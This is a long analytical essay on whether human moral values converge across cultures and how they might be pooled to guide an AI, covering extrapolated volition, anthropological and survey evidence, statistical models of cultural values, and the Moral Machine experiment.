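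Replacing votes with bargaining creates a different danger. In one version, representatives of different views negotiate, and if they fail, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 99 percent of people want a good world, which is worth 1 to them, and 1 percent want to torment everyone else, which is worth −100 to the victims. If the talks fail, the majority's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, so they would accept almost any deal that spares them, even one that gives the 1 percent everything else. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and agrees that it rules out such a lottery as the starting point.

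### Reasons to expect agreement

Logic alone won't make everyone's values converge. As Arbital points out, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips could understand every moral argument, reason without error and still not care. Any convergence among people must therefore depend partly on their shared psychology.

They do share a good deal of it. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, lists judgements that people make in very different times and cultures. For example, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return favours, and that someone who deliberately harms others deserves to be shunned or punished. Sharon Street attributes this mainly to natural selection, because creatures that attacked their own offspring or sought out predators left few descendants. (Whether this shared core can serve as a definition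 of human values is a separate question.)

Yudkowsky adds that goodwill accumulates across people in a way that hatred doesn't. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everybody well, so their wishes add up. However, hatred cancels out only when it is mutual and about equally strong. If 95 percent of a population hates the other 5 percent, the minority's hatred cancels very little of the majority's.

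The better argument for convergence is that many moral disputes depend on facts. People who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about its effects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes. The philosopher Peter Caven gives a more surprising example in *Moral Disagreement* (2015). The Akan of West Africa condemn sex with the child of one's mother's sister but encourage it with the child of one's father's sister. They believe that people inherit their blood from their mothers and a kind of spirit from their fathers, so only the first cousin is a blood relative. The Akan may share other people's objection to incest and disagree only about who counts as close kin.

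Differences in circumstances can also look like differences in values. A starving community may leave its old people to die even though it cares about them as much as other communities do. Self-interest may also cause disagreement. For example, slave owners had an obvious motive to believe that slavery was just. Caven warns against using this explanation without evidence of a particular motive, because anyone can accuse an opponent of bias.

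Religion is the hardest case for the claim that better knowledge would bring agreement. If the existence of God and the authority of the Qur'an are matters of fact, a procedure that gives everyone the facts has to include which religion, if any, is true. That might remove much disagreement, but few believers would accept the procedure if they expected the result to contradict their faith. Caven also doubts that all religious beliefs are purely factual. A belief about what counts as sin, for example, contains a moral judgement.

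Professional philosophers have more time than most people to study each other's arguments, yet the Kantians and utilitarians among them still disagree about what makes an act right. Derek Parfit thought it too early to conclude that they always will, because people have pursued secular ethics for only a short time. He may be right, but his hope for future agreement is not evidence that it will happen.

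### Does abstract agreement settle anything?

People who disagree about specifics may agree on something more general. One person loves pizza and hates seafood, another has the opposite tastes, and both want tasty food. Some supporters of convergence expect the same of values, so that people who seem to want incompatible societies would turn out to share a goal such as human flourishing. General descriptions leave out detail, so different wishes often fit the same description.

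But the details matter again as soon as somebody has to choose. Suppose Leila and Tom both want the local school to help children flourish. They also agree on the facts about three schools, including how well each would develop children's faith and their independent judgement. Leila gives faith 70 percent of the weight and independent judgement 30 percent, while Tom does the reverse.

| School | Faith | Independence | Flourishing by Leila's weights | Flourishing by Tom's weights |
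|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 9 | 3 | **7.2** | 4.8 |
| Secular | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | **7.2** |
| Badly run | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Leila and Tom can use their shared goal to rule out the badly run school, but not to choose between the other two. Learning more about the schools wouldn't help them choose, because they disagree about what flourishing consists of. People with different tastes in food can eat different meals, but Leila and Tom have to share a school. Similarly, everyone wants a better world in the abstract, but that doesn't resolve disagreements about what would make it better.

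People with different values might also agree on a procedure. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to building the other's number into a machine, but both might accept a machine that works out the mass from evidence. In the same way, people might agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes without knowing the result.

The physicists have good reason to accept the machine because the electron has a mass for it to find. People with different values may accept a procedure only because each side expects to win. Yudkowsky imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who agree to include all of humanity because they think everyone who reflects long enough will turn to Islam. An atheist might accept the same procedure because he expects religion to disappear. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is as fragile as that of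 the two gentlemen who chose to duel because each expected to win. They would have a stronger reason to agree if the procedure were fair even to the losers, as people accept a court without expecting to win every case. But its authority would then come from its fairness, and people would still have to agree on what fairness requires.

### Brandt's study of the Hopi

A moral disagreement is fundamental if it would remain even when both sides agreed on all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Showing that a disagreement is fundamental requires ruling out every other explanation. Brandt thought anthropologists had never done this for a single case, so he tried it himself. He lived among the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*.

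Hopi children caught birds and small animals as pets and played with them so roughly that they broke the animals' bones and eventually killed them. Brandt expected most white Americans to find this abhorrent. Caven writes that Brandt asked village elders about the practice. They knew of it and were puzzled by his concern.

Brandt then looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference. He asked, for instance, whether the Hopi thought animals couldn't feel pain, or would be rewarded in the afterlife for entertaining children. He found no such belief, and concluded in 1954 that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

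The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams gave two replies. The first is that an outsider can never be sure two cultures are judging the same act. Children in some society who kill their aged parents may see it as sparing them a slow death or sending them to a happier afterlife, and someone who sees only murder is judging a different act. A few interview questions can't uncover everything an act means to the people who do it, so a study like Brandt's can't fully separate values from beliefs.

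This is a good reason for caution about Brandt's result. But if no evidence could separate values from beliefs, a researcher couldn't show that people with different beliefs share values either. Caven adds that people from different cultures understand one another well enough to trade and negotiate, so they can probably learn how others see an act and then judge it on those terms. He also cites Jesse Prinz, who finds it odd to suppose that culture deeply shapes people's beliefs but not their values.

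Moody-Adams's second reply is that Brandt wasn't justified in treating Westerners as a single group. Many Western parents give their children pets that die of neglect, and many people are untroubled by factory farms. Some Hopi whom Brandt didn't interview may have objected to the children's games. This criticism fits the survey evidence that people differ more within countries than between them. It weakens the claim that *cultures* disagree about animals, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. If some Americans care about animal suffering and others don't, the same question arises within the United States, and an AI that extrapolated everyone's wishes would still have to deal with it.

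### Honour, riots and a small town's scapegoat

In 2008 the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued that psychologists had found better evidence than Brandt's. They relied on work by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the "culture of honour" in the American South, where people are more likely than Northerners to approve of answering an insult with violence.

In one experiment, Nisbett and Cohen sent hundreds of identical letters to employers across the country. The writer asked about a job and said he had been convicted of manslaughter. He explained that a man had boasted in public of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to step outside, and that he had accidentally killed the man in the fight. More than 100 employers replied, and those in the South were more sympathetic on the whole.

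Surveys showed a similar pattern. About 80 percent of Southerners and 65 percent of Northerners strongly agreed that a man has the right to kill to defend his family, and 19 percent of Southerners and 13 percent of Northerners thought violence "extremely justified" in response to various insults. These differences are modest, since if the two groups were the same size, region would account for about 3 percent of the variation in answers about defending family and less than 1 percent in answers about insults.

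Nisbett and Cohen traced the difference to herding. Many settlers in the South came from herding families in places such as Scotland, where a reputation for violence helped protect a herder's animals from theft. Herding no longer dominates the Southern economy, so Doris and Plakias argued that today's circumstances can't explain the difference away. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* disputes this history and explains honour as a set of rules for competing over prestige. On this account, honour cultures differ even more deeply from liberal ones, which strengthens the case for fundamental disagreement in some respects. But the paper also finds honour's principles plausible in certain settings, so people who reflected carefully might accept both sets of values for different situations.

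The experiments have weaknesses. Brian Leiter objected that Southern employers may have thought the killing excusable, not right. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser pointed out that the published figures cover only the strongest answers. The remaining Northerners may have agreed less emphatically, in which case both groups gave the same verdict. Caven replies that a difference in degree can still come from weighing honour or peace differently, and that it would probably become a difference in verdict in closer cases, such as punching a stranger over an insult in a bar. That is plausible, but the survey included too few such cases to show it.

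Doris and Plakias also used a study by Kaiping Peng, Doris and two colleagues of Americans of mostly European descent and Chinese people living in China. Participants read about a town where a member of an ethnic minority has committed a murder. The police chief and the judge knowingly imprison an innocent member of the minority to prevent deadly riots against the group. Most of the American participants said the officials had acted wrongly. The Chinese participants were more likely to accept the officials' actions and to put the main blame on the rioters.

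The researchers also asked about facts, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether riots would harm the minority, and found no significant difference between the groups. This makes the study more convincing than the surveys on honour. Still, participants might have differed on something the researchers didn't ask about, such as whether people would lose trust in the courts if they discovered the truth. Some people in each group also agreed with the other group's majority.

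Fraser and Hauser preferred a different example. In one study, some rural Maya seemed to draw no moral distinction between causing a harm and allowing it to happen, a distinction that most other groups draw. If careful reflection didn't change this, they and those other groups would still disagree about many cases, including some in medicine.

None of these studies gave people unlimited time to reflect. Researchers also disagree about what would count as a mistake. Some philosophers treat strong emotion as a distortion, while others think it can help people notice what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore says it is too early to estimate confidently how much disagreement is fundamental. Still, the evidence makes it hard to argue that none of the disagreement is fundamental.

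### Where reflection starts

Even a perfect reasoner has to rely on some values to evaluate others. Street argues that people can test a value judgement only against the facts and their other value judgements, some of which they must hold fixed, at least for the moment, while they examine the rest. If the whole starting set is badly mistaken, comparing the judgements with one another won't reveal the mistake. Street likens this to cleaning something with contaminated tools.

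She argues against the view that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them. Evolution favoured judgements that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel entitled to kill other males' offspring, and females might not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might hardly care about our own survival. Such creatures would have started reflecting from different judgements and probably ended with different ones.

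This argument is about evolution rather than culture, and all humans share an evolutionary history, so it is compatible with broad agreement among people. It does cast doubt on whether such agreement would show that the shared views are true, since everyone might agree only because they started from similar instincts. But the point about reflection applies to culture too. If two people start from different judgements about family and freedom, each may revise their views carefully and end up with a consistent set that the other rejects.

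The order in which people reflect on their beliefs can also matter. Suppose a woman believes, from most to least firmly, that adults may choose how to live, that grown children should obey their parents, and that marrying outside the faith is acceptable. Her parents oppose mixed marriages. Whenever two of her beliefs clash, she drops the weaker one. If she first compares freedom with obedience, she drops obedience and still accepts mixed marriages. If she first compares obedience with her view of marriage, she stops accepting mixed marriages, and later drops obedience too.

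An ideal reasoner could correct this by revisiting her earlier conclusions. Once she has given up obedience, she has no reason left to reject mixed marriages. But revisiting conclusions doesn't always help. A person torn between devotion to a religious community and personal independence might join a monastery or travel the world, and after twenty years either life could seem clearly right to the person who had lived it. Anyone extrapolating that person's wishes has to choose one path or report that there is no single answer.

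Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict a range of possible outcomes and to leave questions open where the range was wide. He also accepted that different ways of setting up the procedure might lead to different stable results. If the first definition of what people "would want" produced no agreement, he would let the programmers try a few others, and he suggested a limit of three. The limit is sensible because someone who tries enough definitions will eventually find one that produces agreement, even if people's values don't really converge.

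The fourth condition, having grown up further together, raises a similar problem. People who spend years together often become more alike, partly because they persuade each other and partly because they want to fit in. Yudkowsky wanted to include only the social influences that people would approve of. But people from different cultures may also disagree about which influences to approve of, for example about whether deferring to elders is wise or a response to social pressure.

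### What happens when people deliberate

Researchers can give ordinary people information and time to talk, although they cannot run ideal reflection as an experiment. The best-known American attempt is America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* They brought together registered voters, recruited to resemble the national electorate, for a long weekend. The participants read briefing materials with arguments for and against proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They discussed the proposals in moderated small groups and questioned experts from different sides. They and a control group that stayed at home answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

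Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. For example, Republicans became less supportive of making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to come legally, and Democrats became less supportive of government bonds for newborn children. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. The control group changed much less, so news events are unlikely to explain the results.

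These changes took only one weekend, and they suggest that people would revise some of their political attitudes after hearing more. They don't show which part of the weekend mattered, because participants received information, met opponents in person and followed rules of polite discussion all at once. A person may stop supporting a policy because they have learned that it is expensive, or because they have come to like the people it would hurt. The organisers' choice of materials, experts and proposals may also have affected the results.

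The experiment tested informed discussion, which is much less than ideal reflection. Most of the questions concerned particular policies, and someone can change their mind about immigration law while caring just as much about security. The participants were all American voters and shared most of their country's institutions. Many of them still disagreed afterward, and bringing Americans closer together on the minimum wage is probably easier than bringing Swedes and Pakistanis together on divorce.

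## How should values be modelled if they vary with culture?

The most plausible model combines ideas that researchers usually defend as separate models with different predictions. People nearly everywhere recognise similar moral concerns, but they rank them differently, depending on how safe their lives are and on what earlier generations taught and rewarded. People within a culture also differ a great deal, so a model has to describe individuals as well as averages.

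| Model | Why cultures differ | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concerns | They give the same concerns different weights | A society that rejects one of the concerns |
| Circumstances | Some are safer and richer than others | Values that don't change even generations after a danger has passed |
| Learning and institutions | Earlier generations taught and rewarded different things | People from different traditions who agree as soon as they live in the same conditions |
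| Distributions | They contain different proportions of the same types of people | Types that exist in only one culture, or many people who fit no type |

### Shared concerns, different weights

According to moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, people everywhere share five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Cultures, and political camps within them, differ in how much weight they give to each. Two people who care about both fairness and loyalty may therefore disagree about whether to report a brother's theft to the police.

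In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) use game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's result depends on what others do, to derive a different list. They argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. For example, two people who want the same land can avoid a fight if they can see who would win and the weaker one gives way. According to the theory, this is why people admire both bravery and deference. The full list has seven behaviours: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. The theory predicts that no culture considers any of them bad in itself.

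To test this, Curry and colleagues searched an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies from six regions of the world. They read 3,460 paragraphs, mostly about ethics and norms, and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. In the exception, one anthropologist reported that the Chuuk of the Pacific admired open theft because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

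The study is strong evidence against the view that the moral rules of different cultures have nothing in common, but weaker evidence that all seven rules are universal. The researchers found approval of respect for property in 90 percent of the societies and of helping family in 78 percent, but approval of fair division in only 15 percent. They think the gaps partly reflect what anthropologists happened to write down, and they found more of the seven rules in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. They also counted fair division only if it settled or prevented a dispute, which excluded general praise for sharing.

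The study can't show how societies rank the seven behaviours, because the researchers recorded only whether people approved of a behaviour, not how strongly. They had the impression that rankings differed. Family seemed to come before the group in some societies and after it in others, and the duty to take revenge only sometimes outweighed the wish for solidarity. Many disputes are about such rankings. Two societies that both praise helping family and helping the group can still disagree about whether a mayor should give his nephew a job. The theory predicts that societies give more weight to the kinds of cooperation they depend on most, but the study didn't test this.

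In a comment accompanying the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom asks what evidence would refute the theory. His question is fair because the theory allows people to condemn cooperation that undermines some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. A defender could explain away almost any counterexample like this. A harder test would be to predict a society's ranking from how its people make a living, before looking at its moral rules. Bloom adds that every culture has moral views about sex, which have no obvious connection with cooperation.

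Cultures may share even the weights. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* reports experiments with dilemmas in which saving some people means that others die. American students had rated the worth of various people, such as a nun, a soldier or a terrorist, relative to a chimpanzee set at 1,000 points. The researchers used these ratings to predict the choices and response times of British and Chinese students. For the Chinese students, a model based on the ratings alone explained 32 percent of the variation in the averaged results. Adding a bias towards doing nothing raised this to 93 percent. The British students showed little or no such bias. Culture may therefore affect how readily people act, but not how much they value different people.

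This conclusion probably goes too far. The researchers deliberately used general categories of people and left out examples such as a cow or Jesus, whose value depends on a person's religion, so they excluded many of the cases where valuations are most likely to differ. A reluctance to interfere can also be a moral value, and calling it a bias doesn't rule that out.

### Values that respond to circumstances

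Inglehart attributed differences in priorities to existential security, the feeling that one can take survival for granted. He argued that people give priority to whatever is scarce, so those who are poor or in danger care most about order and safety, while those who feel secure care more about freedom and self-expression. He also argued that people's priorities mostly settle before adulthood, so a society's priorities change mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

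Suppose that 20 percent of people who grew up in hardship put self-expression ahead of order, compared with 60 percent of those who grew up in safety. In a country that becomes safe this year, the overall share will hardly change for the next decade or two. It will reach 40 percent once half of the adults have grown up in safety, and 60 percent only when the last of the older generation has died. The theory therefore predicts a wide gap between old and young in countries that have recently become rich, and a narrower one in countries that have long been rich or poor. If most people changed their priorities with every recession and recovery, this part of the theory would be wrong.

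Wealth alone doesn't produce the change. Kuwait and Qatar are very rich, but people there give strongly traditional answers in the World Values Survey. A defender of Inglehart can reply that oil money arrived quickly and without the changes in work that usually come with wealth. If that is right, a country's income is a poor measure of whatever changes people's values.

In 2011 the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues compared how "tight" 33 nations were, meaning how strong their social norms are and how little people tolerate those who break them. Nations with a history of dense population, food shortages, natural disasters, disease or attacks by neighbours tended to be tighter. Gelfand argues that groups in danger need to coordinate and that strict norms help them do it. Pakistan was the tightest nation and Ukraine the loosest, although Ukraine has suffered famine and repeated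 invasion. One exception doesn't refute a general tendency, but it suggests that something besides threat matters. The sample is also small, especially because neighbouring nations aren't independent cases.

European data raise a similar difficulty. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte et al., 2020) studied 30 countries, almost all in Europe. Where incomes and life expectancy were lower and inequality was higher, people gave more priority to tradition, conformity and security. This fits Inglehart's theory, but many of the poorer countries in the sample were also once communist. The comparison can't show whether people there value security because life is harder now or because of what they and their parents lived through under communism.

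### Values that people inherit and learn

In a 2019 study, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, the economist Jonathan Schulz and two colleagues traced some present-day differences to medieval marriage rules. They argue that from about the year 500, the Western Church broke up Europe's clans by banning marriage between cousins and other relatives. Without clans to rely on, people had to deal with strangers, and they developed institutions for doing so, such as guilds and self-governing towns. The researchers found that populations with longer exposure to the Western Church had weaker kinship ties and were on average more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. The pattern also appeared among regions within Europe.

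Their most useful comparison is among children of immigrants who grew up in the same European countries but whose parents came from different parts of the world. The children's values still differed in line with their parents' origins. If values depended only on present circumstances, these differences should be much smaller. But immigrant families from different places may also differ in income or in how others treat them. The comparison also doesn't show that the Church caused the original differences, since the regions it controlled had other things in common.

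Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, propose a psychological explanation of how values change and why they often don't. They distinguish what people want for its own sake from what people believe will get it for them. According to their theory, people can come to want something for its own sake in two ways.

One is reward and punishment. In an experiment that Rigoli and Lennon describe, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with sickness to make it unattractive, but the rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, because the cue had become a goal in its own right. Similarly, a medieval French serf whose lord punished disobedience might come to value obedience itself, even when nobody was watching.

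The other is imitation. Children aged three to five initially didn't care about receiving plastic discs, but after watching other children receive the discs, they worked harder to get them. People tend to imitate those who resemble them or have high status, and they often imitate the majority, so imitation usually preserves existing values.

Rigoli and Lennon therefore expect a period of conflict when a society changes. The first people to experience the new rewards adopt new values, while others keep copying the old majority. They suggest this happened in England early in the Industrial Revolution, when some textile employers embraced innovation and efficiency but many others kept to the guilds' values of tradition and regulation. The culture of honour in the American South, which Nisbett and Cohen traced to herding, would also fit this account, since it seems to have persisted after herding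 declined.

Rigoli and Lennon present no new data, and their historical examples are hard to interpret under their own distinction between values and beliefs. They follow historians who argue that the Black Death led peasants to desire freedom, because it killed about a third of Europe's population and made the surviving workers harder to replace. But peasants may have wanted freedom all along and revolted only once they had a chance of winning. In that case, the plague changed their beliefs about what they could get rather than their values. The rat experiment suggests that a better test is whether people keep pursuing a goal after it has stopped benefiting them.

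### Counting types of people

All of these models can describe a culture by its average, but Witte and colleagues object to using averages for Schwartz's values. Averaging suits Schwartz's arithmetic test, whose questions all measure one ability, whereas people in the same country can have opposite value priorities.

The researchers counted types of people instead. Each of Schwartz's ten values has an ideal type, who ranks that value first and the others according to their position on the circle. Someone of the stimulation type, for example, ranks stimulation first, then its neighbours hedonism and self-direction, and puts security, conformity and tradition last. The researchers correlated each respondent's answers with all ten ideal rankings and assigned the person to the closest one if the correlation was at least 0.5. They then described each country by the share of people in each type.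 In Finland, 32 percent belonged to the universalism type, compared with 2 percent in Lithuania.

About 30 percent of people fitted none of the types, ranging from 19 percent in Sweden to 54 percent in Israel. The test is lenient, since someone who ranked the ten values at random would pass it roughly a third of the time. Some who failed may have answered carelessly, but others may hold combinations of values that Schwartz's theory treats as unlikely, such as strong commitments to both universalism and power. A model that leaves these people out describes a culture incompletely, but an average doesn't show them at all.

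In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt derived the types from data on 61,299 people in 33 countries instead of deciding on them in advance. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. Six groups described the data best, and all six were present in every country. One group, whose members care much more about other people's welfare than about their own success, made up 36 percent of the French and 4 percent of the Russians. Together with a smaller group that combines concern for others with openness to change, it accounted for 45 percent of people in the Nordic countries, 41 percent in Western Europe, 16 percent around the Mediterranean and 12 percent in the post-communist countries.

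The French and the Russians therefore differ considerably on average, but a Frenchman can find Russians who share his priorities. *Whose Values Support European Institutions?* similarly concludes that the main divisions in values are within the European Union's member states rather than between them.

Counting types can also show how a culture changes. Suppose a country's average on some value rises from 5 to 5.4. Everyone may have moved up by 0.4, or a tenth of the population may have moved from 3 to 7 while nobody else changed. The average is the same either way, but in the second case the country may have a new political movement.

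The six groups may not be natural kinds of people, though. The largest, with 38 percent of respondents, consists of people who only weakly prefer some values to others. Magun and colleagues accept that its members probably have a distinct way of answering questionnaires, but argue that this doesn't explain all of their answers. Values may also vary gradually from person to person, in which case the method divides a continuum into groups. Both studies cover only Europe and a few neighbouring countries, so neither can show whether the same types exist in Nigeria or Fiji, where Schwartz and Bardi found unusual rankings.

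### A multilevel model

A multilevel model describes people within cultures and cultures within humanity, all at the same time. In its simplest form, the score of person *i* in culture *j* is

*y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + c<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>.*

Here *μ* is the general mean, *c<sub>j</sub>* is how far the culture's true average lies from it, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is how far the person lies from the culture's average. The model assumes that the values of *c* and *e* each follow a bell curve around zero, with variances *τ²* and *σ²* respectively. It resembles the earlier sum of baseline, cultural push and individual deviation, except that *μ* is the mean of the cultures, not the culture-free baseline.

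The model is most useful when a survey reaches few people in some cultures. It estimates a culture's average as a compromise between what its members answered and the general mean:

*estimate = w × (average of the culture's respondents) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = n ÷ (n + σ²/τ²)*

and *n* is the number of respondents from that culture. Suppose people score a value from 0 to 10, the general mean is 6, the variance within cultures is 9 and the variance between them is 1. The between-group share is then 10 percent. A survey reaches six members of a small culture, and their average is 4. The weight *w* is 6 ÷ (6 + 9), or 0.4, so the estimate is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6, or 5.2. If 900 people from a large culture also average 4, the weight is 0.99 and the estimate is 4.02. The same average answer gives two very different results.

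This makes sense because the average of six people is typically off by 3 ÷ √6, or about 1.2 points, which is more than the typical distance between a culture and the general mean. An average of 4 could therefore easily be due to chance. Over many cultures with six respondents each, the compromise reduces the average squared error from 1.5 to 0.6.

But the gain isn't the same for every culture. If the small culture's true average is 4, the expected squared error rises from 1.5 to 1.68. In this example, roughly one in sixteen cultures is more than about 1.9 points from the general mean, and their estimates get worse. So the method is most likely to be wrong about small cultures with unusual values, and it makes them look more like everyone else than they are. This problem arises in practice because a representative survey of 1,000 people includes only about six members of a minority that makes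 up 0.6 percent of the population.

The best remedy is to interview more people. With 81 respondents from the small culture, the weight on their answers rises to 0.9 and the estimate falls to 4.2. If that isn't possible, researchers can pull the estimate towards the average of similar cultures instead of the average of all humanity. If cultures in the same region average 4.5 with a variance of 0.5, the weight on the six answers is 0.25 and the estimate is 4.4. Somebody has to decide which cultures are similar, though, and region is a poor guide to how countries outside Africa rank the ten basic values. Researchers should also report the uncertainty. The original estimate of 5.2 has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so a true average of 4 is quite possible.

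The multilevel model can include most of the other explanations. Researchers can test Inglehart's theory by adding a term for how secure people were in childhood, which pulls the estimates for small cultures towards those for cultures with similar security. They can represent inheritance with a term for kinship or religious history. Fitting both terms together shows how much each predicts after allowing for the other, but not which is the cause. The model needs a separate equation for each shared concern. To represent types of people, researchers have to replace the single bell curve within each culture with several groups.

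### Does a question mean the same in two places?

None of these models can correct for a question that means different things in different countries. Researchers check for this with tests of measurement invariance. They treat each answer as the result of an underlying value that nobody can observe directly:

*answer = starting point + slope × value + random error.*

The starting point shows how readily people agree with the question regardless of their values, and the slope shows how strongly their answers depend on the value. There are three tests, each stricter than the last.

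| Test | What must be the same in both places | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | The general structure of values |
| Metric | The slopes as well | How strongly a value is linked to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The starting points as well | Average scores |

Suppose that in one country a person's answer to a question about obeying rules is 1 + 0.5 × how much they value conformity. In another country the translator chose a milder word, so people agree more readily and the starting point is 1.6 instead of 1. Someone who values conformity at 6 answers 4.0 in the first country and 4.6 in the second. If researchers assume that the starting points are equal, they will conclude that people in the second country value conformity 1.2 points more (0.6 ÷ 0.5), even though people in both countries value it equally.

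Researchers can detect the mistake if they ask several questions about conformity and only this one shows a gap. But if people in the second country agree more readily with *all* the questions, their answers look the same as if they valued conformity more. Passing the scalar test is necessary for comparing averages, but it doesn't guarantee that the comparison is right. The tests also need many respondents from each culture.

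Comparing rankings instead of scores removes the effect of a person's tendency to agree with everything, but a bad translation of one question can still move a value up or down the ranking. Magun and colleagues argue that they don't need to test their groups for invariance across countries, because they want one classification for all of Europe. This is a reasonable way to describe answers, but if Russians and French people understand a question differently, two people in the same group may not have the same values.

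### The evolved part that people share

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that for AI systems that try to learn human values, those values should be defined as the preferences that evolution gave people as social animals. These range from liking flowers and mild weather to a sense of fairness. The author finds Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition too vague and wants a definition based on an existing science.

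These preferences give only a partial ordering. They clearly rule out killing everybody, but they don't settle how to balance individual rights against group cohesion. Many kinds of society and many possible goals for an AI would be compatible with them. In the comments on the post, the author explains that the definition covers only what the great majority of people agree on because they share the same genetic adaptations.

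However, the definition can include conditional rules. If people who grew up while their society was in danger consistently gave more weight to cohesion, that tendency might itself be an adaptation. If so, human values would include that conditional rule. This is an attractive way to combine shared human nature with the findings of Inglehart and Gelfand, because two cultures could follow the same rule and still have different priorities. But even a universal rule might not be a specific adaptation. Rigoli and Lennon's theory could explain the same pattern through ordinary learning, if people in dangerous times saw loyalty rewarded and came to value it for itself.

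One commenter objects that people with shared genetics still have different blood and tissue types, so they could have different "ethical types" too. The author had already suggested that 2 to 4 percent of people may carry gene variants that give them different values, and admitted that the proposal doesn't specify what to do about them. The commenter thinks politics suggests a split closer to fifty-fifty, at least for values that people can't satisfy individually.

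The comparison with blood types is fair, because evolution often keeps several variants in one population. Twin studies also suggest that genes explain some of the differences in political attitudes within a country. The even split in politics is weaker evidence, because parties adjust their programmes to win about half the votes, and people with the same values may vote differently if they disagree about facts. The author doesn't reply to this objection directly. The general answer, that the definition doesn't cover disagreements, is consistent but leaves the same gap as the unanimity rule.

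The commenter also argues that many of the shared preferences are matters of taste that need no public policy. The author replies that a city-planning AI still needs to know that people like flowers. That is true, but knowing such preferences doesn't help with moral disputes.

Another objection is that people evolved to favour their own tribe, so a definition based on evolution may lead to tribalism. The author replies that in a connected world of eight billion people, some of them in nuclear-armed alliances, it makes sense to treat the whole species as one tribe. The commenter answers that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other right now. The author's reply may be good advice for today, but it doesn't address what people evolved to want.

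The author accepts that evolved preferences can be a bad guide in modern conditions. For example, people evolved to like sugar and fat, and many now become ill from eating too much of both. When such a conflict has no easy fix, the author would have the AI discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. So the proposal still relies on a limited version of the extrapolation it was meant to replace.

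## What has happened when AI systems were trained on pooled human judgements?

Developers have trained AI systems on people's judgements for years. Among the chatbots that researchers have compared with survey populations, answers lean towards the secular and individualist side of world opinion. This isn't a clean test of pooling, because the people who supplied the judgements weren't a representative sample of the world. But it does show how much the values a chatbot expresses depend on who judges, which options they compare and what the company adds afterwards.

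### The Moral Machine

In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a website that asked visitors to choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes would kill. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million of these decisions, made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

The dilemmas varied nine factors at once, including the number of people in each group, their age, their social status and whether they were crossing legally. Averaged over the other factors, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

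The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and a stronger one for sparing women and the physically fit.

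These comparisons use standardised scores, which show how unusual a cluster is compared with other countries but not how large the difference is in percentage points. Two clusters can therefore look very different on the chart even if people in both prefer to spare the young. This fits the idea that cultures share many moral concerns but weigh them differently.

The sample is a bigger problem. People chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues say the respondents probably resembled internet users with an interest in driverless cars. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If every respondent had one vote, some countries would have over 4,000 times the weight of others because the game was more popular there.

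That matters because some of the researchers did propose a vote. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Awad has described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive. But he and two of his co-authors also worked with Ritesh Noothigattu on *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which proposes using the same data to automate decisions. The system learns a model of people's preferences from their answers, then resolves each new dilemma by picking the option that would win a vote among them. The paper argues that pooled opinion can guide a machine when there is no agreement on the correct ethical principles.

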